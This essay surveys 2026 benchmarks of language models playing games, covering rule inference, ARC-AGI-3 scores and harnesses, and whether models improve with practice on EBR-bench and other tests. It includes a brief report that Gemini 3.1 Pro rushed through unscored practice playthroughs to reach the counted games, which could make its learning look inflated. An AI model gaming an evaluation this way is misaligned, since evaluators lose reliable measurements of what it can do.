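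After the walker goes to the cellar, the complete state of the game is `(at cellar)`. A careless reader would probably also include the lamp, which has disappeared because no rule carries it over to the next turn and anything the rules do not produce counts as false.

In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four language models the rules of 35 such games, including chess, checkers and versions of Pac-Man and Snake. The models had to work out what the rules implied, not play well, and a program that applies the rules exactly checked their answers. The table shows the share of completely correct answers for two Gemini 2.5 models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

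| Task | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the state after one move | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| List every legal action | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| Give the state after five moves | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Choose five legal moves and give the resulting state | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

Small error rates add up over several moves. A model that gets each move right 95.6% of the time, independently of the others, will get five in a row right 0.956⁵ ≈ 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.4%, although it also had to derive the starting state from the rules. Its accuracy fell steadily as the researchers increased the number of moves to ten. It did worst on games with deeply nested rules, in which one condition depends on another that depends on a third.

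Some failures were probably due to formatting rather than logic. In a game called battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct state after five moves only 30% of the time, while the weaker Flash model was always right. Świechowski and colleagues attribute the low score to the game's complex interactions. But they also report that Gemini repeatedly produced invalid syntax in this game after identifying all the relevant facts, and an answer that the checking program can't read scores zero. Gemini's wrong answers in this game earned no partial credit, whereas a model that had merely lost track of the game would usually get a few facts right.

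In other mistakes, the models relied on prior knowledge instead of the stated rules. In some versions of checkers, the starting state lists the white squares, but no rule carries them into the next state, so they disappear. The models often kept them. The description of a farming game left out two common-sense rules about a player's goods, and the Gemini models applied them anyway. When asked directly whether the description had mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission, so it could evidently read the rules as written even though it did not reliably follow them.

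To find out how much the models relied on familiar words, Świechowski and colleagues replaced every name in the rules and repeated the five-move task. With numbered terms, the fifth line of the walker's game might become

`(<= (legal term1 (term2 ?y)) (true (term3 ?x)) (term4 ?x ?y))`

The game itself is unchanged. Two other versions used random strings of letters and digits, or unrelated words such as "chair" and "forest".

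| Names in the rules | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Numbered terms | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Unrelated words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The researchers call the overall loss mild and conclude that strong models can reason without familiar words. This is a fair reading of Gemini 2.5 Pro's results, since the model could hardly have got 64.3% of the states exactly right by recalling games it had seen under other names. But it doesn't fit GPT-OSS, which lost about four-fifths of its accuracy even in the easiest renamed version.

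However, the size of the loss does not measure recall, because some of the loss comes from confusing text, which would trouble a person too. Random strings and numbered terms are equally meaningless, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro did six points better with the strings, perhaps because `term14` is easy to confuse with `term41`. Unrelated words are worse still because their meanings conflict with the rules. The difficulty also grows with the length of the task. With numbered terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro's disadvantage was 8.9 points after one move and 18.1 after ten.

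Renaming may also fail to hide the game. A game in which two players take turns marking nine cells, and any of eight lines of three wins, is noughts and crosses whatever the cells are called. Altering the rules is a stricter test, because a model that recognises the game will be misled by what it remembers. Yu and Lu altered Minecraft's recipes, and the rules of the farming game were altered by accident.

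### New versions of popular games

Both methods depend on existing games. A researcher who writes new ones has to decide what kind to write, and Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, give a philosophical argument for their choice. People design games as small versions of activities that matter in life, such as planning, negotiating and finding their way. A game spreads only if other people can learn and enjoy it. Together, the games people have made or could make therefore exercise nearly every human skill. A machine that could learn any of them as well as a person with the same amount of practice would have something like human general intelligence. Ying and colleagues call this space the "Multiverse of Human Games", and weight each game by how likely people are to create it and pass it on. By contrast, the 2011 proposal to sample from all games a language can describe would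 mostly produce games nobody wants to play.

The argument is plausible for the whole space of games, but a test can only use a sample. Phone games draw on an odd sample of human skills, and popularity is at best a rough guide to what matters in life.

Ying and colleagues began with 7,500 entries from Apple's top charts in 15 countries and 500 independent games from the online shop Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5, then had a language model select those that suited the test. A game had to be playable within a few minutes, have a score, work as a small web program and require little specialised knowledge, which ruled out poker. These practical conditions exclude most games that involve long planning or complicated social interaction, and the researchers acknowledge that the resulting 100 are mainly casual games.

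Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from a description, and another program tested it for bugs. A person then played it and requested changes, on average 4.7 times, until it worked well. The whole process took about half an hour per game.

People rated the rules and mechanics of the new versions 85.6 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games. This similarity supports the claim that the test represents real games, but it weakens the claim that the games are new. Keeping 90 of the 100 games private protects their code, but a model may have read about the originals, and many human players may have known them too.

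The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes apiece. Seven models played each of the 100 games three times. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the harness paused the game every second, showed the model recent screenshots and its own notes, and prompted it for the next second's key presses in five short segments. For each game, the researchers expressed the model's score as a percentage of the human median and raised any result below 1% to 1%. They then took the geometric mean of the 100 results, which is the 100th root of their product.

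The best model's score of 8.5% is a geometric mean, not its typical result in a game. All the models got almost nowhere in 30–40% of the games and usually reached 10–30% of the human score in the rest. A model that scores 25 in 65 games and 1 in the other 35 has a geometric mean of 25^0.65 ≈ 8.1, although its ordinary average is 16.6. The score therefore depends heavily on the games in which a model fails completely, and on the decision to count those as 1 instead of some other small number.

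To find out why the models failed, three annotators rated how much each game required each of seven abilities. The models did worst on games that required memory, planning and working out how the game's world behaves, and they scored lower on games that required more of the abilities at once. Slow reactions don't seem to be the main cause, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games that hardly depended on timing.

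This diagnosis is reasonable, but it rests on how the games were labelled rather than on what went wrong when the models played them. A game that demands a lot of memory probably demands other things too, so the ratings can't isolate one missing ability. All seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, also date from 2025, and Ying and colleagues found no significant difference between the top six.

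### ARC-AGI-3: discovering the rules by playing

The models in AI GameStore received a description of each game, but in ARC-AGI-3 the player isn't told the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes each game as a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each cell in one of 16 colours. The player has up to five keys, a key to undo the last move, and the option to click on any cell. Nothing changes between the player's moves, so speed doesn't matter.

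A level might have grey walls, a blue L-shaped block and the hollow outline of an L that points another way. The player presses the first key and the block moves up. The other arrow-like keys also move it, but nothing happens when it reaches the outline. On the way back, the block crosses a white tile and rotates. The player guesses that the block must match the outline, steers it over the tile until the two shapes match, and returns to the outline. The level ends and another begins, perhaps with two blocks or a tile that changes colours.

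The designers used only ideas they consider basic to human thinking, such as solid objects, simple geometry, gravity and the notion that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of keys or green lights for "go". Each game also has to differ from the others. The designers checked whether one program could solve two games with less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, which would mean the games were probably too alike.

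Ten members of the public tried each candidate game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level on their first encounter. The statement that people can solve all the games is based on this test and does not imply that most people can solve each one.

The baseline for the score is roughly the human median. If the baseline is *h* actions and the agent needs *a*, it scores

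*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

for that level, up to a cap of 115%. An agent that uses twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, and levels the agent doesn't finish count as zero. An agent that completes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions therefore scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25% = 10%, although it has solved most of the game.

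The penalty discourages trial and error. A 2025 preview version ranked agents by the levels they completed and used the number of actions only to break ties, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). An agent could take up to 96,000 steps in one game. The two best entries relied on partly guided trial and error over large numbers of actions, an approach that would score almost nothing under the current rules.

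### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The table shows later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*. It includes ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a pattern and applies it to a new grid.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
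| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (updated) | October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
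| GPT-6.2 | November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The harness explains part of the rise. GPT-5.6's 7.78% comes from the standard harness, whereas the figures for GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2 match their results with the more generous one, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 also needed the adapter for its perfect score. But GPT-6 Astra far outscored GPT-5.6 with the standard harness too.

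Several models that do well on ARC-AGI-2 do badly on ARC-AGI-3. Inferring a pattern from examples that someone has chosen is easier than working out what to try. Battleday and colleagues similarly found that Gemini 3.1 Pro could win most of their games only when it knew the rules. Training may also have helped more with the older puzzles. ARC-AGI puzzles represent colours as numbers, and Gemini 3 named the right colours in its reasoning although the prompt had not said which number stood for which colour. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as a sign that the model had seen a lot of ARC-AGI data.

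GPT-6 Astra finished the levels, using fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of them and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected efficiency to separate people from machines even after machines could solve the games. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording details such as the turn, its position, what it carried and which way it faced.

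Astra's score depended much less on its reasoning effort than on what it could retain. With the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort. With the adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to none. Although Astra used actions efficiently, the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, whereas the human testers received around $13 per game before bonuses.

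These scores are strong evidence that current models can discover unfamiliar rules, since the 55 games are not public and the player has no instructions to recall. The foundation warns that a company could still train a model on thousands of generated games in the same format, and the scores alone can't show whether anyone has done so. The test is also narrow. ARC Prize points out that the games always respond in the same way to the same actions and have a definite end. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, accepted that the result was impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the robustness of the ability the key open question and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

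### Whether a specialised harness should count

The Provider Adapter offers a company's general-purpose memory features, while other harnesses are built specifically for ARC-AGI-3. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) presents one called Schema, which makes the model write its theory of the game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. In the block-and-outline level, the model would have to write down what the white tile does and test that against earlier moves before acting on it. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the 25 public games, compared with 13.33% under the standard harness. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99%.

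For the two high scores, the researchers replayed any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or more reasoning effort and kept the better result. Anyone can also study the public games, and the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves, to show how little a score on them can mean. Even so, a gain of 82 points with the same underlying model is too large to come from retries alone. GPT-5.6 could apparently do most of the reasoning if something made it work methodically.

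The foundation regards such a method as the designers' contribution, since its human testers received no coaching. As evidence, it cites harnesses that researchers built using three of the public games and then tried on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concludes that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games. Its example is more mixed, because neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, and the harness did carry over to one of them.

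ARC Prize therefore lists these systems separately, on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Entries must be general-purpose and reproducible, but their makers report most of the scores themselves. ARC Prize's annual competition instead invites specialised agents, which must run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track in December 2026 with 72.56%, according to Faisal. An agent described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, using a compressed open model on a single graphics card. It tests its guesses with short series of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, none of which would have been enough alone.

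Both sides have a point. A score with a specialised harness is good evidence of what people can achieve with a model, but poor evidence of what the model would do unaided. What a model can do unaided also changes over time. The foundation predicted at the launch that companies would build the best general ideas from harnesses into their models, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique and was later trained into models. By September, ARC Prize had observed GPT-6 Astra doing much of what Schema had required of earlier models. PRO-LONG, the harness that Fox and colleagues also used for NetHack, let Astra run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

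## Repeated play: whether models improve with practice

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an agent works out a game the first time it plays, but for much practical work it matters more whether the agent would play better the tenth time. New employees are usually slow and make mistakes, and employers accept this because they expect them to improve.

To detect learning, researchers have to let an agent play the same game repeatedly and compare its later results with what it can do without practice. Suppose one agent completes 12 objectives in both its first and tenth playthroughs, while another goes from 4 to 9. The first agent plays better throughout, but only the second has learned from playing. A new model that scored 15 from the start would set a record without necessarily being any better at learning.

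### What carries over between games

The model itself does not change between games, so any improvement has to come from the text in its prompt. The same was true of Voyager, though its skill library stored programs instead of notes. The record of a long game soon becomes too long to fit in the prompt, and the agent then depends on its own notes and on summaries of the earlier text.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that each compaction, which summarizes earlier work, may leave out details such as why a particular fix failed. OpenAI therefore gave its coding tool Codex notes that persist from one stretch of work to the next, and kept the old record searchable.

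The content of the notes matters as well. ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra keep shorthand notes on ARC-AGI-3 that included unfinished plans. Such plans help an agent continue the level it is playing, but a lesson for the next game has to be more general. In an invented game, for example, a traveller ignores a wolf, loses a little strength to it every turn, and collapses just short of the inn. The note "A wolf attacked me near the bridge on day 2" is accurate but of little use later, while "Drive off animals before travelling on, because one action now saves strength every turn" could improve play in every later game. To benefit from experience, the agent has to work out which decision caused the bad result, write the lesson down, and act on it at the right moment.

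### A test built on an obscure board game

The most detailed test of this ability uses Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* gives three reasons for the choice. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. It consists almost entirely of cards, so a model's poor vision can't explain a poor result. And the player has to make a strategic decision about which cards to put in their deck, as well as tactical decisions on every turn of a long game.

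A full campaign lasts 20 to 25 in-game days. Epoch AI uses only the first five, which take an experienced player two to four hours. In those five days a player can achieve up to 21 objectives, a mix of completed missions, unlocked rewards and notable events. The agent gets the rules, a map and a tool for looking up cards, but has to discover the objectives itself. It plays the same five days ten times. Epoch AI tells it that only the last two playthroughs count and that it can use the first eight to explore and learn. Its score is the better of the last two.

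Most of the tactical difficulty comes from fatigue. In many games an attack reduces the player's health, but in Earthborne Rangers it removes cards from the top of the deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The same pile of cards therefore serves as health, time and resources. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gives the average fatigue per round for different players and the number of rounds it allows them each day. The figures fit a simple formula, in which a 24-card deck loses one card per round in any case and *f* more through fatigue:

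rounds per day ≈ 24 / (1 + *f*)

An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and so gets 24/1.6 = 15 rounds in a day. A random player takes 3.5 per round and gets 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 and got 7.7 rounds, about half as many as the expert. They often went straight for an objective and left the creatures around them free to attack, like the traveller with the wolf.

### Thirty playthroughs without improvement

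In Epoch AI's first results, published in July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played the five days 30 times. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives completed by the one experienced player who was then the human baseline. Newer models scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

Part of the explanation is that the models experimented little with their decks. The player builds a deck before each playthrough, and Epoch AI estimates that the best deck may allow twice as many objectives as the worst. The main choices (four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles) give 32 types of deck. Most playthroughs were free for experiments, so a sensible player would try many of these types. Yet each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games, and some used one type in all of them. Newer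 models were no better, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Claude Opus 4.8.

Gemini 3.1 Pro cut its practice short by ending playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could, in order to reach the six games that counted. Its fatigue was very low in those games, which would look like excellent play to anyone who saw only that number.

Epoch AI also gave the models a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of, and they achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives. This modest gain suggests that better notes alone would not have closed the gap, since the models had trouble acting on good advice. Tests with the hint booklets for Infocom's text adventures had shown much the same thing. However, Epoch AI later wrote a more explicit guide that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow, and this had a larger effect. The models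 evidently found specific instructions easier to follow than general advice, which is what a player's own notes mostly contain.

The July result was preliminary. Epoch AI had run each model only one to three times, and it acknowledged that other tools or a different harness might have led to better play. A few informal trials with code execution and with the coding tools Claude Code and Codex made no significant difference. Epoch AI concluded that models "remain fairly limited by their training distributions", but said that focused training could probably raise their scores on this game and similar ones. Improvement from such training would not show that a model can learn from its own play.

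### How to measure learning

Over the following weeks Epoch AI changed the test so that it could put a number on learning. For an agent, the learning score compares two separate experiments:

learning = (better of the last two playthroughs in a run of ten) − (better of two playthroughs in a run of only two)

The short run gives the agent no time to practise, so it must aim for the highest possible score at once. If the long run ends with 10 and 13 objectives and the short one yields 9 and 7, the learning score is 13 − 9 = 4. Epoch AI also used runs of 18 playthroughs for a time, but dropped them because the extra practice had little effect and cost a lot.

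It is important to take the better of two playthroughs on both sides of the comparison. If an agent's scores vary around a fixed average with a standard deviation of two objectives, the better of two playthroughs will, on average, score about 1.1 objectives above it. Comparing the better of the last two playthroughs with a single early one would therefore make the agent seem to have learned even if it hadn't.

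The measure still misses some learning. An agent that learns a great deal in its first playthrough and uses it in the second will also score higher in the short run, and the subtraction removes that gain. Nor does the method show what the agent has learned. Every playthrough covers the same five days, so an agent could improve by becoming a better tactician or simply by finding out where the objectives are. Both count as learning from experience, but only better tactics would help much in another game.

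People can play the game for the first time only once, so Epoch AI measures their improvement as the better of their two scored playthroughs minus the better of their first two. This could exaggerate human learning, because the players knew their early games would not count and might not have tried hard. Epoch AI reviewed the records and found nobody doing this. It also expects that beginners would have scored low however hard they tried, since the rules take hours to learn. The risk of exaggeration is greater with an agent. Gemini's four abandoned playthroughs would have set a very low starting point and made its improvement look very impressive.

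Epoch AI recruited 15 human players from the personal and professional networks of the test's creators, and two dropped out. The players took part between 15 July and 15 August 2026. Their experience with games in general, and with this game, varied. They played through a text interface built on the agents' game engine, had nearly the same information as the agents, and were asked not to look for help online. Epoch AI paid $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a bonus of 25% for reaching 10 objectives and 50% for 15. Because ten playthroughs take so long, participants could stop early if they said in advance which two games would be their last. One human player has since achieved all 21 objectives.

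The thirteen people came from the creators' own circles, so they are not a representative sample, and the bonuses gave them a reason to try hard that most research participants lack. They are still a much better baseline than one expert's recollections.

### The outside audit

Epoch AI had hired Generality Labs to audit the first version of the test. The auditors praised Earthborne Rangers as a game benchmark, calling it "extremely well constructed, rich and complex". They found one bug in the game engine, which Epoch AI fixed in August. Their main criticisms concerned learning. An agent could carry lessons forward only in its notes and summaries, and they thought the harness managed both so poorly that it held the agents back. Epoch AI accepted some of their suggestions and rejected others.

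| Auditors' suggestion | Epoch AI's response |
|---|---|
| Turn off notes or compaction to see what each contributes | Partly adopted, through the comparison with runs of two playthroughs |
| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly | Declined, because keeping good notes is part of the ability under test |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18, then stopped because they added cost and little else |
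| Warn agents before compaction and time it to fall between games | Declined, because coping with compaction is also part of the ability |
| Use one method of compaction for every model | Declined, so that each model runs with the method its own company provides |

The first reply only partly answers the criticism. Playing two games instead of ten greatly reduces note-taking, but it also reduces any other benefit practice might provide, and the learning score can't be used to tell whether an improvement came from the notes or the summaries. Epoch AI considered turning both off impractical because models compact their context several times in a single playthrough. Turning off only the notes would presumably be feasible and would show how much they add.

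ARC Prize and OpenAI had the same dispute over reorganising notes in ARC-AGI-3. The auditors saw agents fill their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and leave contradictions in them. A harness that forced the agents to reorganise their notes would probably improve their play, but Epoch AI preferred to measure models "out of the box". It concedes that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the most that models could learn.

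Epoch AI's own experiments support the auditors on how much the handling of memory matters. In August, it compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction near each model's full capacity, around 900,000 for most models. With the smaller limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These differences are as large as the learning that the test is meant to detect. It is odd that GPT-5.5 played better when it could remember less, but a long record may distract it, as it seemed to distract the models that played Infocom's games.

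### The powerful card

At the time of the audit, learning scores were close to zero or negative, meaning that some models did no better, or did worse, after practising. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, which achieved all 21 objectives in more than half its attempts by exploiting a single card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that summarises the researcher's reports. The card let a player bypass most of the game's difficulties, including fatigue and the need to plan efficient journeys.

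Epoch AI banned the card in September 2026 because it wanted to measure more than whether a model can find "one weird trick". It called Astra's approach legitimate and noted that the best player in the human study had used it too. Earlier models had played the card without realising its full potential. When Epoch AI reran several of them without the card, their scores did not change significantly, so it left most of the older results in place.

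One argument against the ban is that finding a card worth more than all the others is the sort of discovery that practice should lead to, and the July models were criticised largely for failing to explore different decks. On the other hand, once a player has found the card, its score is already at the maximum, so the test can't measure any further learning. A player might also spot such a card by reading its text before playing any games. Astra's perfect scores are therefore strong evidence that it could analyse the game and weaker evidence that it improved with experience. However, the ban makes the comparison with people less exact, since the best human player had an advantage that the models no longer have.

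### Models begin to improve

By October, Epoch AI was reporting clear gains from practice. In one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained between two and three. In July, a guide written by an expert had added at most 3.5 objectives, though the models were weaker. Epoch AI attributes the change to better notes, because it observed that more capable models took better notes and then gained more from practice.

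Epoch AI now usually runs each experiment five times, which may be too few to rule out luck as the cause of the smaller gains. If the standard deviation between runs were three objectives, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 1.9, so a gain of two or three could be luck. A gain of five would be less likely to be luck, but it is weaker evidence if one picks it out from the results for several models and settings.

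More recent results point in the same direction. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Ou leaves out Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps because it improved a lot in only one setting. The comparison with people mixes the two ways of measuring learning, but if the method used for people overstates how much they learn, the gap between people and models is even smaller than it appears.

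Two players with equal gains could still differ in how well they play, and even in how well they learn. A player who starts at 4 objectives can gain up to 17 more, while one who starts at 16 can gain at most 5, and the last few are probably the hardest. As first scores rise, EBR-bench will become less able to detect learning. Even so, the best models no longer show the flat lines seen in July, which had held for about four months.

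### People and agents on three small games

Guo and colleagues looked at moves instead of scores. They had 32 people, including master's and doctoral students, play one of three games repeatedly. Each game has a tempting mistake. In Four in a Row, beginners extend the longest visible line and miss threats that take several moves. In a small version of Othello, they flip as many discs as possible and end up with nowhere to move. In CircleCat, where the player places walls to trap a cat before it reaches the edge of the board, beginners put each wall next to the cat and leave the exits open.

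A computer program gave every legal move *a* a value *V*(*a*), and the researchers turned the values into shares that add up to 1:

*P*(*a*) = exp(*V*(*a*)/*τ*) / Σ exp(*V*(*b*)/*τ*)

The sum runs over all legal moves *b*, and *τ* controls how strongly *P* favours the best one. A player's score is the average difference between *P* for the chosen move and *P* for the tempting one. If three moves have values 0, 1 and 2 and *τ* is 1, their *P* values are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the tempting move is the worst of the three, a player who chooses the best move scores about 0.58, and one who chooses the tempting move scores 0. A second measure uses only positions where the tempting move is clearly bad and counts how often the player chooses something better.

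By these measures, people improved within about ten games. From their first three games to their last three, all 12 players of Four in a Row chose the column the solver rated best more often, and all nine players of CircleCat got better at closing off exits. In Othello, 10 of 11 improved in the positions where the choice mattered most, but only 7 of 11 got better at keeping moves available. The last result is weak evidence of improvement, since 11 coin tosses would produce at least seven heads about 27% of the time.

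These improvements hardly affected how often people won. Between the first ten games and the last ten, the median win rate rose from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row, stayed at 0% in Othello and stayed at 20% in CircleCat. The opponents were strong, so a player could learn a good deal and still lose. The comparison is also rather crude, because some participants may have played only 11 games, and their first ten and last ten would then have nine games in common.

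Guo and colleagues then tested four "self-evolving" agents, which revise their own strategy notes after each match, over 128 matches, several times as many as the human players had. The agents' moves sometimes improved, but only temporarily. In all three games, three of the four agents won none of their first ten matches and none of matches 66 to 75. The fourth, EvolveR, began with a 10% win rate in Four in a Row and CircleCat and fell to zero in both.

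The agents sometimes lost despite having relevant advice. Before its 50th game of CircleCat, an agent called CEL had a long strategy text that recommended sealing the gaps shared by several escape routes. In that game, it waited until the cat was one step from the edge and blocked one exit, and the cat escaped through the next. CEL then added to its notes. In game 51, the cat again came within a step of the edge, this time with two exits open. CEL blocked one, noted that the other was still open, and lost in the same way.

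In Othello, ReasoningBank entered an endgame with two legal moves and correctly decided to work out concrete sequences instead of relying on general principles. It later had to pass twice because it had no legal move, and lost by 12 discs to 24. In the next game it again passed twice and lost by 11 to 25. Its review of that game described how it had run out of moves but not the much earlier mistake that led to this, so the note was accurate but would not help it in later games.

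Some failures were unrelated to memory. In its 50th game of Four in a Row, CEL announced a winning move that would complete a vertical line, but it had misjudged the position and went on to lose. Practice does little for an agent that can't predict the effect of its next move. A stronger language model might simulate the board correctly and make good use of the same notes, so the study is better evidence about these agents than about learning from notes in general. GPT-6 Astra's precise records of positions on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that current models have this problem much less.

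EvoTest, one of the four agents, won no games here, but this is weak evidence of how well it learns on Jericho. A text adventure normally stays the same from one attempt to the next, so an agent that finds a jar of grease in the kitchen can note the location and go straight there next time. In Othello, an agent will seldom meet the same position twice after the opening, so it needs a principle that covers new ones. Earthborne Rangers falls between the two because the places and missions stay the same while the cards vary.

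### Longer attempts and newer models

One day after Epoch AI reported that models did not get better with practice, the Chinese company ByteDance published a seemingly opposite result. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* finds that agents improve steadily as they work on a task, and that the rate of improvement has doubled roughly every three months across model generations. The test has 134 tasks in science, software, games and other fields, and agents work on each for at least 12 hours (ByteDance Seed, 2026). Human experts needed an average of 57 hours on the tasks for which the company recorded their time.

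Average performance follows what ByteDance calls a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when the time axis is logarithmic. In its simplest form the score after time *t* is

*S*(*t*) = *A* / (1 + (*t*₀/*t*)^*k*)

where *A* is the highest score the agent approaches, *t*₀ is the time it takes to get halfway there, and *k* sets the steepness. If *k* is 1 and the halfway point comes after four hours, the agent has 20% of its eventual score after one hour, 50% after four and 75% after 12. Each further gain takes longer than the last. The curve fits the averages almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.998), though averaging over many tasks smooths out the sudden jumps and long pauses that a single run may contain.

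The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of improvement. An EdgeBench agent keeps working on one problem and receives feedback designed to help it improve, much as a programmer reruns the tests after each change. An EBR-bench agent has to restart the game and keeps only what it has learned. A score that rises over 12 hours doesn't by itself establish learning, because an agent that tried random solutions and kept the best would also improve its score, quickly at first and then more slowly. Distinguishing learning from random search would require giving the agent a new but related problem afterwards.

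Continual Learning Bench takes that approach. In a talk published by Snorkel AI (2026), its co-developer Parth Asawa explained that each series of problems has a hidden structure that an agent can discover only if it has memory. Strategic games are one of the benchmark's six fields. The benchmark measures whether the first nine problems helped with the tenth, which is closer to what people mean by experience than a long attempt at one problem or ten attempts at the same five days.

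New models are getting better at games faster than any agent does through practice. In SpireClimb, another Epoch AI test, models play the card game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the leading models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs and Astra won 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

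Models know a lot about Slay the Spire, which is nearly ten years old, so Epoch AI also tested them on the sequel, released in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the hardest setting, where top players win about 95%. That setting is easier than its counterpart in the original, so Astra's higher win rate in the sequel doesn't mean it plays that game better. But the result makes it unlikely that Astra relies mainly on remembered advice about the original. All of these win rates measure how well a model plays, not whether it improves over repeated runs.

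An experiment with AgenticSTS, an agent for the same game, tried to measure how much memory contributes. Two versions with different memory played ten games each, and one won three while the other won six. This gap could be due to chance, since a gap of three or more wins would occur about 37% of the time even if the memory made no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between winning 30% and 60% of games, the researchers would have needed about 42 games with each version.

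## Matches between models: chess, poker, Werewolf and Diplomacy

An agent that practises Earthborne Rangers faces the same five days every time, so a given score always means the same thing. In a match, the difficulty depends on the opponent. A model that wins 80% of its chess games may be strong or may have met weak opponents. Its win rate will fall when a better model joins the pool, even if it plays as before. But matches don't become too easy as models improve, because the opponents improve too.

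### From wins to ratings

Researchers usually turn match results into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength *s* and sets the probability that player *i* beats player *j* at

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

Suppose players A, B and C have strengths of 6, 2 and 1. A should beat B in 6/(6+2) = 75% of games, B should beat C in 67%, and A should beat C in 86%. A program finds the strengths by adjusting them until each player's expected number of wins equals the actual number, counting a draw as half a win. Elo ratings put these strengths on another scale, where a player of strength *s* has a rating of 400 × log₁₀(*s*) plus a constant. A's lead over B is 191 points.

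Multiplying all three strengths by ten would change none of the predictions. The results therefore determine only the players' relative strengths, and someone has to choose the zero point of the scale. The model also assumes that strength is a single quantity, so it can't represent a case where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

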